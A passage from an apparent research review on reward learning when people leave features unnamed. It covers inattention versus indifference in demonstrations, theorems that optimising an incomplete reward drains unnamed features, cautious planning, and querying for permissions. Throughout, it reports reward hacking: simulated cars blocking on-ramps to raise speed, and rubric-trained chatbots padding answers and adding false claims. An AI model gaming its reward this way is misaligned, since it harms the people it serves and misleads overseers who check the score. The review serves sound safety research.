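Here β₁ measures how reliably the person's movements follow their preference about the first feature, and w and φ are the usual weights and feature values. β and w appear in the formula only as a product. That product is zero whether the person is indifferent to the feature (w = 0) or inattentive to it (β = 0), so the formula predicts the same behaviour in both cases.

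The robot can at least work out which features are in doubt. When people control a feature, its value should vary little from one demonstration to the next. To learn how much variation to expect, Merker and colleagues simulated people who attended to each possible combination of features. The robot compares the variation it sees with these simulations. If a person was equally likely beforehand to ignore or control the distance to the laptop, and the observed variation is six times as likely from someone who ignored it as from someone who controlled it, there is an 86% chance that the person ignored it.

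Ignored features include many that nobody cares about, such as the distance to an apple on the table. A language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, and it is instructed to remove a feature when unsure. This reduces the number of questions, but in some cases it assumes that people don't care about a feature they may have only overlooked. Someone with an unusual reason to protect the apple would never be asked about it.

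The robot then asks for new demonstrations that focus on the feature in doubt. When it fits the weights, it uses a low β for that feature in the old demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and the reverse for the other features. The old demonstrations therefore hardly affect the weight of a neglected feature. A swap, by contrast, treats neglect as evidence that the weight is zero.

### Twelve people and a robot arm

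Merker and colleagues tested the request with 12 people, who each gave demonstrations under three conditions by guiding a real robot arm carrying a mug. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's behaviour, on a scale from 0 (the worst available movement) to 1 (the best).

| What the robot did before the new demonstrations | Average change |
|---|---|
| Asked for a demonstration | −0.018 |
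| Showed how it would currently move, then asked | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was uncertain about, then asked | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative, although all the changes were small. It didn't significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the twelve people preferred it. Another five preferred to see the robot move first, even though people in that condition often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn.

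Much of the benefit came from the robot's assumptions about people's attention. It used the separate β values only when it had named a feature, because otherwise it had no information about what people were focusing on. Without those values, the same demonstrations changed the result by −0.017, no better than the other conditions. When the researchers used the separate values in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

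The request was also ambiguous. Some people who heard that the robot was uncertain about the laptop kept the mug as far away as possible. Others moved closer than before to show what they considered a safe working distance. As a result, average distances from the named object barely changed.

The study can't show whether such a request separates indifference from inattention. The researchers told everyone at the start, and again before each condition, that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people, so nobody was supposed to be indifferent to these features. The robot also always named the right feature, because the researchers had chosen it. An indifferent person who hears "focus on the laptop" might keep the mug away from it just to comply, and the robot would then learn a preference that the person doesn't have. Merker and colleagues suggest first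 asking whether the feature matters.

But the study does show that inattention can look like indifference. When the robot asked people to focus on distance from a person, their distances from the laptop varied about 3.4 times as much between participants as when it gave no guidance, even though they had all been told that the laptop mattered. A learner that saw only their movements could easily have inferred that some of them didn't care about the laptop.

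Economists face the same question when they ask people to choose between jobs or products, and they call ignoring a feature "attribute non-attendance". *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* compared a simple statistical model with one that let the strength of people's preferences vary. The simple model classified far more people as ignoring features of the job offers, probably because it counted weak preferences as none. Better models can thus separate a weak response from no response, but they can't show why someone doesn't respond to a feature.

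Reminding people to pay attention may help them consider more features. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics, preferences* estimated how many people attended to each feature of a livestock market before and after a reminder. In one model, the share who considered only the market fee fell from 77% to 49%. Some of these people had apparently overlooked features they cared about, although practice could also explain part of the change.

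### When silence is worth more

How much a learner can infer from a person not mentioning a feature depends on how likely the person would have been to mention it if it mattered. Suppose the learner gives a feature a 50% chance of mattering, and people never mention features that don't matter. The figure below for open lists comes from Bond and colleagues' first study, and the others are assumptions.

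| How the learner asks | Chance of a mention if the feature matters | Chance that an unmentioned feature matters |
|---|---|---|
| One answer only, with three equally important features | 33% | 40% |
| An open list | 44% | 36% |
| A menu on which people can tick several features | 80% | 17% |
| A direct question about each feature | 95% | 5% |

In the top two rows, a person's silence about a feature hardly changes what the learner should believe. Peng and colleagues' swaps treat the last column as zero in every case. The swaps are therefore most defensible when there are only a few features and the person can see them all on a menu and name more than one. The mushroom tasks came close to these conditions because participants saw a short list of features.

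Direct questions are the most reliable but take the most effort, and people may say that everything matters. Improving the open list takes less effort. In *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that people listed more objectives when they saw the names of relevant categories, or when they were challenged to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. The additional objectives were just as good as the others. A car could similarly ask, "Was there anything about the other traffic?" In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues leave open whether neglected features matter and ask people to compare options that differ in those features.

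### Testing the swaps on real people

A fairly simple study could measure how often a learner is wrong to treat an unmentioned feature as unimportant. Participants would compare simulated drives by their own tastes and explain each choice in their own words, from a menu, or by answering a question about each feature. They would later see the pairs that the learner had generated from their explanations, mixed in with other pairs. For example, if a participant had mentioned only lane-keeping, the same two drives would reappear with their distances to other cars swapped.

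If people nearly always kept their original preference, the swaps would be safe for that way of asking. If they often switched, the share of switches would directly measure how many of the invented labels were false. The researchers should also repeat some of the original pairs, because people sometimes change their minds even when the pair is the same.

The researchers could separate indifference from inattention by reminding a random half of the participants, before the later pairs, that the drives also differ in distance. If only the reminded half began to choose by distance, the others had probably overlooked it. If neither half did, the participants were probably indifferent to distance.

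The reminder could also create a preference by suggesting that distance ought to matter. To test for this, the researchers could remind another group about something trivial, such as the colour of the other car, and ask everyone to choose again a few weeks later without a reminder. A lasting preference for distance would be better evidence that the passenger had cared about it all along.

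## What happens when a system optimises only the named features

A learner can predict people's choices well and still behave badly, as Tien and colleagues' robots did. Leaving out a feature creates the same risk, because a system that acts on the learned reward searches through options that nobody compared.

Suppose the passenger has named only lane-keeping, and the learner has given distance to other cars a weight of zero. The passenger's weights are still 0.1 for lane-keeping and 0.6 for distance. The first three drives in the table are ordinary ones, in which careful drivers do well on both features. The car finds the fourth by searching all possible drives for the best lane-keeping. In that drive, it stays in the exact centre of its lane even when a lorry drifts towards it.

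| Drive | Lane-keeping | Distance | Passenger's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 4 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Careful | 8 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Best possible lane-keeping | 10 | 1 | 1.6 |

Ranking the three ordinary drives by lane-keeping alone gives the right order, so comparing them can't show that a feature is missing. The car then picks the fourth drive, which the passenger would like least.

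*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports the same pattern in several simulations. In one, a few autonomous cars shared the road with human drivers. The true goal was to shorten everyone's commute, but the cars were rewarded for average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The trained cars raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

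In a second simulation, a system set lockdown rules during a pandemic, and its reward left out the political cost. In a third, a system gave insulin to diabetes patients, and its reward put the price of insulin ahead of their health. The table shows the true reward in each case. Numbers closer to zero are better, and the units differ between rows.

| Simulation | Ordinary behaviour | Optimising the flawed reward | The same, with a penalty for unusual behaviour | Optimising the true reward |
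|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty kept each system close to ordinary behaviour, where the flawed reward was still a good guide. It prevented the harm in all three cases, but in the pandemic it achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement, compared with more than four fifths in the other two. The fourth column also overstates how well the method would work in practice, because it shows results for the best type and strength of penalty, and finding those requires knowing the true reward.

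### When features share a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when an incomplete reward must lead to a bad outcome. In its model, a person cares about several features and always wants more of each. The features all draw on a shared resource, such as money, time or attention, so once it is used up, more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a robot a reward that covers only some of the features, and the robot maximises that reward.

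Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every unnamed feature will be at its lowest possible value. If an unnamed feature were any higher, the robot could raise its reward by moving a little of the resource from it to a named feature, so the state wouldn't be final.

According to the second theorem, full optimisation will eventually push the person's utility (their true satisfaction) down to any given level or below, however low that level is, if at least one unnamed feature can fall far enough. This holds whichever features the person names, provided that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. That condition is typically met because of diminishing returns, where each further unit of resource spent on a feature adds less utility as the feature grows.

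In a small example, a person values two goods, a and b, with utility ln a + ln b. There are 10 units to divide between the goods, so a + b = 10. The person names only a.

| a | b | Reward from the named good (ln a) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

A robot that starts in the top row of the table helps at first, because the person has too little of a. Past the even split, it lowers the person's utility while its own reward keeps rising. The last step in the table raises the reward by only 0.01 and lowers utility by 2.29. As b approaches zero, utility falls without limit.

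Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward the system for only two of these. Utility rises at first, then falls below its starting level, whichever two they choose. The loss has a limit if the neglected features can't fall below zero. Under the example's resource limit, balancing all four features evenly gives a utility of 20, while maximising two and letting the other two drop to zero gives 14.1.

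### Remedies within the model

One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing any feature the person didn't name. If a is 2, b is 4 and four units are unused, the robot can raise a to 6 and leave b alone, which increases utility from 2.08 to 3.18. Any gain in the robot's reward is then also a gain in the person's utility. But the robot has to hold constant features that nobody has told it about, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult.

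The person can also update the reward at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of b for a tiny gain in a, and the only safe response is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot takes from unnamed features only what it can use for named ones. At each update, the person should name the features that would currently add the most utility per unit of resource. At a = 8 and b = 2, a little more b is worth about four times as much as the same amount of a, so the person should name b. They prove that this leaves the person better off as long as the person steps in before the robot has changed too much.

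Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. In each round, the person names the features with the highest and lowest value per unit of resource, and the robot trades one against the other while keeping the rest constant.

These results depend on the person knowing which feature matters most at the moment. A passenger who credits lane-keeping after every drive would keep naming it even when a different feature mattered more.

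People may be able to correct a reward without naming any features. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a system on a reward that a person has written, then compare its behaviour with that of a safe reference system. Where the comparisons contradict the reward, their method mainly lowers the score of the rejected behaviour. In their tests, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, although simulated people made all the choices.

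### What survives outside the model

Optimising a named feature can improve an unnamed one, because real features don't always compete. A car that slows down, for example, may leave more room and also brake more smoothly. Many losses are also limited. If a law kept b at 1 or more in the two-good example, utility could not fall below 2.20. Real systems rarely optimise as far as they could, and developers change a reward when they see bad results.

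Many learners also keep some weight on features that nobody named. Basu and colleagues' learner can still learn from the passenger's comparisons that distance matters. The theorem doesn't apply to inverse reward design either, in which a system treats a stated reward as evidence about what its designer wanted.

Without the model's assumptions, the loss is not guaranteed to be unlimited, but a weaker form of the first theorem's argument still holds. Wherever a system can gain on a named feature by giving up some of an unnamed one, optimisation favours that trade, however much the person loses. The size of the loss depends on how strongly the features compete and how far the unnamed one can fall.

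Keeping a reward narrow doesn't make it safe. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a reward unhackable if increasing it can never reduce the true reward. They show that a reward with terms left out usually fails this test. The test is strict, though, because a reward fails if it rises while the true reward falls in even one case.

Economists know the problem from contracts, which can't cover every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that AI researchers should likewise expect rewards to be incomplete and design systems with that in mind.

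### Training chatbots on lists of criteria

Training language models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging chatbot replies, tests what happens when a system optimises only the named features. A judge model checks each reply against every criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the reply meets, so a quality that no criterion covers adds nothing to the reward.

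Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. The study shows what can happen when training optimises a long but incomplete list of criteria. The criteria came from a collection that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *RubricHub*, in which medical questions have more than 30 criteria each on average. Language models wrote the criteria in a fully automated process, so the study is not evidence about what people forget.

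A model trained against a rubric can score well while giving poor replies, either because the judge credits criteria the replies don't meet or because meeting the criteria isn't enough to make a reply good. To isolate the second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues used a strong judge during training. Three leading models then compared the trained model's medical replies with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they weren't.

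The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Replies became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' make-up is one cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

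This imbalance is hard to avoid because an author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer can go wrong. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, has the same imbalance, with 76% of the weight given to what an answer includes and 22.5% to what it avoids. Answers to feature queries may have it too. A passenger is more likely to praise a car for keeping to its lane than for not driving close to anyone, though nobody seems to have measured this.

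The judges without the rubric were told to rate the qualities in the table and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. A reader who values thoroughness might prefer the trained model's answers more often than they did. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, but AI models judged that too, and the team trained only one model per setting.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked a model's quality during training. On new medical questions, the model's score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% after 240 steps and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. Both judges used rubrics, so the gap comes mainly from the model exploiting the weaker training judge, not from missing criteria.

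Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's late scores by up to 7 points. Omitting a criterion for one step does little harm because, unlike a criterion that nobody wrote, it counts again later. *RubricArmor* (2026) deals with unwritten criteria by repairing faults in the rubrics before training begins.

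### When stated criteria help

Explicit criteria can also improve training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared rubrics with a judge that gave each reply a single score from 1 to 10. Relative to that judge, their best rubric method raised results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The second gain is smaller but stronger evidence, because the questions are multiple-choice and a model can't raise its score by padding its answers.

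In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave a single overall score. It could therefore consider qualities that weren't on the list, which may partly explain why it did well. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", worked less well than criteria written for each question.

Gunjal and colleagues also varied what the lists contained. A model trained on only the essential criteria scored 34.9% on HealthBench, while one trained on the full list scored 37.2%, so naming more features helped. Removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the language models wrote those criteria badly, because writing them well requires anticipating the most common or serious mistakes.

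HealthBench scores can't show whether these models avoided the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because the benchmark's criteria mostly reward replies for what they include. Mahmoud and colleagues' model also improved on HealthBench, from 21% to 31%, but judges who weren't given the criteria rated its replies on the benchmark slightly worse overall than the original model's.

The studies may disagree partly because they started with different models. Gunjal and colleagues began with a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, while Mahmoud and colleagues began with one that had. In the two-good example, naming only good a helps a person who has too little of it and harms one who already has enough. Similarly, training on a list of features may improve a model that gives poor, incomplete answers but make a better model overdo those features. The studies also used different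 lists and judges, so this explanation is only a possibility.

### Which error costs more

Adding a worthless third good, c, to the two-good example makes it possible to compare a wrongly named feature with an omitted one. The 10 units now have to cover all three goods, and the robot maximises the sum of the logarithms of the amounts of the goods the person names.

| Goods the person names | a | b | c | True utility |
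|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b (correct) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.22 |
| a, b and c | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.41 |
| a only | near 10 | near 0 | 0 | Falls without limit |
| a and c | near 5 | near 0 | near 5 | Falls without limit |

Wrongly naming c wastes a third of the budget, but a and b still each get a share. Nothing protects b if the person leaves it out. The passenger who names lane-keeping instead of distance makes both mistakes, and the omission causes most of the damage.

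The comparison depends on diminishing returns. Most of the learners described so far use a weighted sum, in which the tenth unit of a feature is worth as much as the first. If the features draw on the same limited resource, and a unit of each uses the same amount, such a reward is highest when the whole resource goes to the feature with the largest weight. Suppose the learner has wrongly settled on weights of 0.7 for lane-keeping and 0.2 for distance, and the car has ten points to divide between the two features. It puts all ten into lane-keeping. Under the passenger's own weights, that is worth 1, while ten points of distance would have been worth 6. A wrongly named feature can therefore leave nothing for one that the person did mention.

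*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about features that don't matter. In its simple example, rewarding such a feature lowers the share of acceptable outputs, even though the reward looked accurate in training.

Omitting a feature does little harm if it doesn't compete with the named ones or if the system stays close to ordinary behaviour. Omission is usually the more dangerous error when a system optimises hard, since even a small weight on b would have stopped the robot from using it all up.

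### Why the person may not notice

A passenger who has asked for good lane-keeping will probably check whether the car keeps to its lane, and will see that it does so better than before. People who didn't think of a feature when the system asked about their preferences have little reason to check it afterwards.

The early results can also be reassuring. In the two-good example, the person becomes better off as a rises from 2 to 5, and is no worse off than at the start until a reaches 8. Someone who stops checking after the first good results will miss the decline. The system's own score keeps rising, so it doesn't show the decline either. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge, the training score was still at or near its highest at the end, long after independently measured quality had peaked.

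Some losses are also harder to notice than others. Most passengers would notice a car driving right up to a lorry, but a patient may not recognise a false claim in a long, thorough-looking answer. In the traffic simulation, drivers on the motorway would have had a faster journey without seeing the queues on the ramps. These studies used simulations and AI judges, so they don't show how often real users would notice such losses.

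### Evidence and extrapolation

Researchers have demonstrated this kind of harm in simulators and small language models. Outside the laboratory, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite recommendation systems that optimise engagement and so contribute to clickbait, misinformation and polarisation. These harms plausibly arise because the systems ignore unnamed features, but many other things affect what people read and believe, so this example is weaker evidence than an experiment.

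Claims about much more capable systems rest on theory. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a system that knows its environment very well and pursues a fixed reward based only on outcomes will behave catastrophically unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

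The proofs don't show that real systems will meet these conditions, and a developer who keeps correcting the reward isn't using a fixed one. But correction works only if someone notices the problem in time. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained systems of different capability on flawed rewards in four environments. It found that as capability increased, the true reward fell in five cases and behaviour changed suddenly in four. A developer who tests only a weaker version of a system may therefore see no sign of what a stronger one will do.

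## Leaving room for features nobody named

When the passenger names only lane-keeping, the learner can keep a real probability that distance to other cars also has a nonzero weight, so that later choices can still change its estimate. How easily they change it depends on the learner's *prior*, the probability it gives to each possible weight before it observes those choices.

### How many choices it takes

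Suppose the learner already has the correct weight for lane-keeping, 0.5, and assumes a β of 1. It shows the passenger pairs of drives. In each pair, one drive is better by 1 on lane-keeping and the other is better by 1 on distance. The passenger picks the drive with more distance every time. The table shows how many of these choices the learner needs before it predicts that the passenger will pick distance in the next pair.

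| Prior for the weight of distance | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| Exactly zero | No number is enough |
| Narrow bell curve around zero (standard deviation 0.1) | About 100 |
| Wider bell curve around zero (standard deviation 0.25) | About 16 |
| 90% chance of exactly zero, 10% spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 10 |
| Flat: spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 4 |

In the first row, the learner gives every nonzero weight a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule only multiplies that probability, so it stays at zero. For the bell curves, the tipping point comes when the estimate for distance reaches 0.5. At that point, each choice pushes the estimate up with a force of 0.5, and the prior pulls it back with a force of 0.5 / (standard deviation)². The combined push of the choices therefore balances the prior after 1 / (standard deviation)² choices.

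A learner that starts 90% sure that distance is irrelevant recovers ten times faster than one with the narrow bell curve. Even if it started 99% sure, it would need only 15 choices to recover. The narrow curve allows small weights but puts the chance of a weight of 0.6 or more at about one in a billion, so a learner that starts with it needs a lot of evidence to reach a weight that large.

The flat prior also reacts quickly to coincidences. A passenger who didn't care about distance would still pick the drive with more distance 38% of the time, and would do so four times in a row about 2% of the time.

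Being uncertain about the weight on distance doesn't by itself change how the car drives. A flat prior from −1 to 1 averages zero, so a car that maximises its average expected reward will ignore distance, just as it would with a weight of zero. For the uncertainty to make a difference, the learner has to ask more questions or act cautiously. If the designer is confident that nobody wants less room, the prior can instead run from 0 to 1, which averages 0.5, so the car leaves some room from the start.

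### Aiming questions at neglected features

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues give different features different priors. Their robot learns from demonstrations, then sorts its features into well-taught, underspecified, and irrelevant ones. It separates the first two groups by how much the features vary between demonstrations, as in Merker and colleagues' earlier work, and a language model identifies the irrelevant features.

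| Group | Example when carrying coffee | Prior for the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Distance to the laptop | The estimate from the demonstrations, held as firmly as they justify |
| Underspecified | Distance to a person | Flat |
| Irrelevant | Distance to an apple | Narrow, around zero |

The robot then asks for comparisons between movements, choosing the pair that should reveal the most about the weights. It is already fairly sure of the weights for the first and third groups, so the most informative pairs differ in the neglected features.

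Merker and colleagues tested this in two simulated scenes, with a robot carrying either coffee or a sharp utensil. The simulated teacher neglected one or two of the four relevant features. After five comparisons, the robot's behaviour scored on average 13.0% higher than a standard learner's. After ten, it scored 11.3% higher. The standard learner started from the unmodified demonstrations. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four comparisons in the utensil scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

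A version that used only the narrow prior for irrelevant features also beat the standard learner, but by less. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding what the robot wrongly inferred about neglected features from the demonstrations. When the robot instead classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded a good estimate and started out worse.

In the study with 12 people, the three-part prior significantly improved the learned reward, and it worked best with messages naming the feature the robot was unsure about. Unlike the messages, the prior didn't affect people's workload. Making comparisons was far less physically demanding than guiding a robot arm (3.8 versus 31.7 on a 100-point scale), though the second figure came from a different group.

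The researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when the robot has to identify its own gaps. The demonstrations came from a simulated teacher rather than the participants. The teacher ignored exactly one relevant feature each time, which is probably more regular than the way real people neglect features.

The decision about what is irrelevant is the weakest part of the method. The language model votes ten times on each feature, again treating doubtful ones as irrelevant. A majority is enough to classify a feature as irrelevant, and the strength of the prior depends on the share of votes. After a six-to-four vote, the prior holding the weight near zero is still 60% as strong as after a unanimous vote. In the earlier example, that would reduce the number of contrary choices needed only from 100 to 60.

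Telling people what to focus on makes this worse. The robot then treats their answers as depending only on the named features, so their choices can never raise the weight of a feature that the language model wrongly excluded.

The messages also stopped helping in the simulations with one neglected feature, partly because the robot keeps the sum of its squared weights at or below 1. If the neglected feature's weight grows to 0.9, no other weight can be larger than 0.44, and answers about the neglected feature alone can't correct that. Merker and colleagues suggest widening people's attention again as the robot learns, but haven't tested when or how to do it.

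### Adding a feature without a name

A flat prior helps only with features on the list. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) added one learned feature to four hand-written ones for driving, to capture preferences the list leaves out. The hand-written features were staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. A small neural network calculates the extra feature from the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance to the other car. Training adjusts the network and all the feature weights together so that the total reward predicts the person's choices.

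Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of simulated drives, then 75 more pairs that were the same for everyone. The researchers trained the network on the first 70 choices and used the next 30 to pick the best five of 40 training runs. On the 75 shared pairs, the extra feature improved accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best.

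The extra feature also made the results more personal. Rewards learned from the hand-written features alone led to almost the same drive for nearly everyone. The drives differed once the extra feature was added, and all but one stayed on the road and avoided the other car.

This method needs no explanation from the passenger, so a wrong explanation can't distort the result. But the network has about 600 adjustable numbers, and 70 choices provide at most 70 bits of information, so it could easily fit a few careless answers or a coincidence. The improvement on new pairs shows that it learned more than noise. However, the other car followed the same path in every pair, so a pattern that held only in this scene would also have passed the test, as Tien and colleagues' robots passed theirs. Katz and colleagues warn that using only learned features might require too much data to avoid overfitting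 (fitting accidents in the training data).

The extra feature is also hard to check with the passenger because it has no name. For one driver, it combined driving straight, staying on the road and keeping away from the other car, all of which the hand-written features already covered in some form. The learner can't ask whether the passenger meant such a mixture, but it could show them two drives that differ in it.

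### Acting cautiously where the instructions are silent

A system may have to act before it can collect more choices. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward with only dirt and grass in mind. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and drives straight through it.

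Their solution is to treat the stated reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. The probability of a set of true weights w, given the stated reward, is then proportional to

P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, and φ contains the average feature values when the robot follows the stated reward in the training situations. The product w·φ is therefore the true reward of that behaviour. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other stated rewards would have done.

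The training maps contain no lava, so the value for lava in φ is zero and the weight of lava drops out of the formula. Every possible weight for lava stays as probable as it was before Alice wrote her reward. The robot therefore treats her reward as uninformative about lava, even though the reward formally gives lava a weight of zero.

The robot then has to plan with this uncertainty. Suppose a short route takes four steps, one of them over lava, and a long route takes eight steps on dirt. Each step lowers the reward by 1, and the weight of lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10.

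| Route | Average reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short, over lava | −4 | −14 |
| Long, on dirt | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises average reward takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it choose the long route, which has the best worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible weights.

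In grid-world tests, the cautious robot, even with only raw sensor readings and no lava detector, entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally. It did worse when software first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the software could label lava as the target.

The same rule would keep the robot away from a pot of gold. Gold is new too, so in the worst case it could be as bad as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

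The robot's caution also depends on what it treats as its safe default. If an action has zero reward under every set of weights, the robot will leave it only for something better under all of them. For a car, the default could be stopping or driving as people usually do, and the two lead to very different behaviour. In tests, comparing with the average behaviour from training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

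This approach suits the passenger only when good lane-keeping and plenty of distance went together in all the drives the passenger saw. Naming only lane-keeping would then have produced good drives, so the learner would stay uncertain about whether distance matters. If some drives had good lane-keeping but too little distance, a reward without distance would have produced bad drives. The method would then infer that distance probably doesn't matter, because a competent designer would have mentioned it. A passenger who consistently overlooks distance breaks that assumption, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

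*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies worst-case planning to larger simulations, including the traffic and pandemic ones that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The method trains the system for the worst of all the rewards that have a given correlation, r, with the stated reward during ordinary behaviour. In effect, the system receives the stated reward minus a penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour. The penalty counts about half as much as the stated reward when r is 0.9, and about three times as much when r is 0.3.

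Their systems had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and similar results on the true reward. But designers usually don't know r, and Liu and colleagues note that there is no principled way to choose it. If designers set r too low, the system will hardly improve on ordinary behaviour.

### Asking before changing anything

A system can ask for permission instead of guessing. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an office robot that has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some of those also require moving a box that might contain something fragile.

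The robot sorts features into those it may change, those it must not change and those it isn't sure about. It treats the uncertain ones as forbidden until the person says otherwise. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding unnamed features constant, except that the person can lift the restriction.

Asking about every feature would be tedious, so the robot works out which answers could affect its plans. It finds the best route for different combinations of permissions. If none of these routes would change a feature, the robot has no reason to ask about it. In the office, this rules out one box and one door, leaving the carpet, two boxes and the other door to ask about.

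If the robot may ask about only a few of these, it chooses the set with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking about a different set of the same size, and the maximum is taken over all the permissions the person might give. In 1,500 simulated layouts with ten carpets each, this method's advantage over asking random questions was largest when many features were relevant but the robot could ask about only a few.

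The robot in that study always had at least one permitted route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where it has none. Standing still would change nothing but would be useless, so the robot asks one question at a time until it finds a permitted route or can prove that none exists.

The order of the questions affects how many are needed. Suppose there are two routes to the switch. Both need the same door open, and each also requires moving a different box. The person has a 50% chance of allowing the door and a 60% chance of allowing each box. Asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes. Asking first about the boxes, which are more likely to get a yes, takes 2.24.

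Direct questions like these have an important advantage over asking for reasons, because people often recognise that a feature matters after failing to think of it. Bond and colleagues' students recognised objectives they had missed when they saw a master list. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot has the right features and that the person understands them. The number of questions also rose with the number of carpets.

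The rule is harder to apply to driving. A robot can leave a carpet clean, but a car can't move without changing its distance to other cars, so the passenger would have to set a limit, such as a minimum gap. Zhang and colleagues discuss conditional permissions, such as opening a door only if the robot closes it again, but these increase the number of possible questions.

### When caution is worth the cost

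The drives from the previous section illustrate when it makes sense to protect an unnamed feature. The careful drive scored 8 for lane-keeping and 7 for distance, and the drive with the best possible lane-keeping scored 10 and 1. The passenger's weight for lane-keeping is 0.1, and the weight for distance is either 0.6 or zero.

| Drive | Reward if distance matters | Reward if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
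| Careful | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Best possible lane-keeping | 1.6 | 1.0 |

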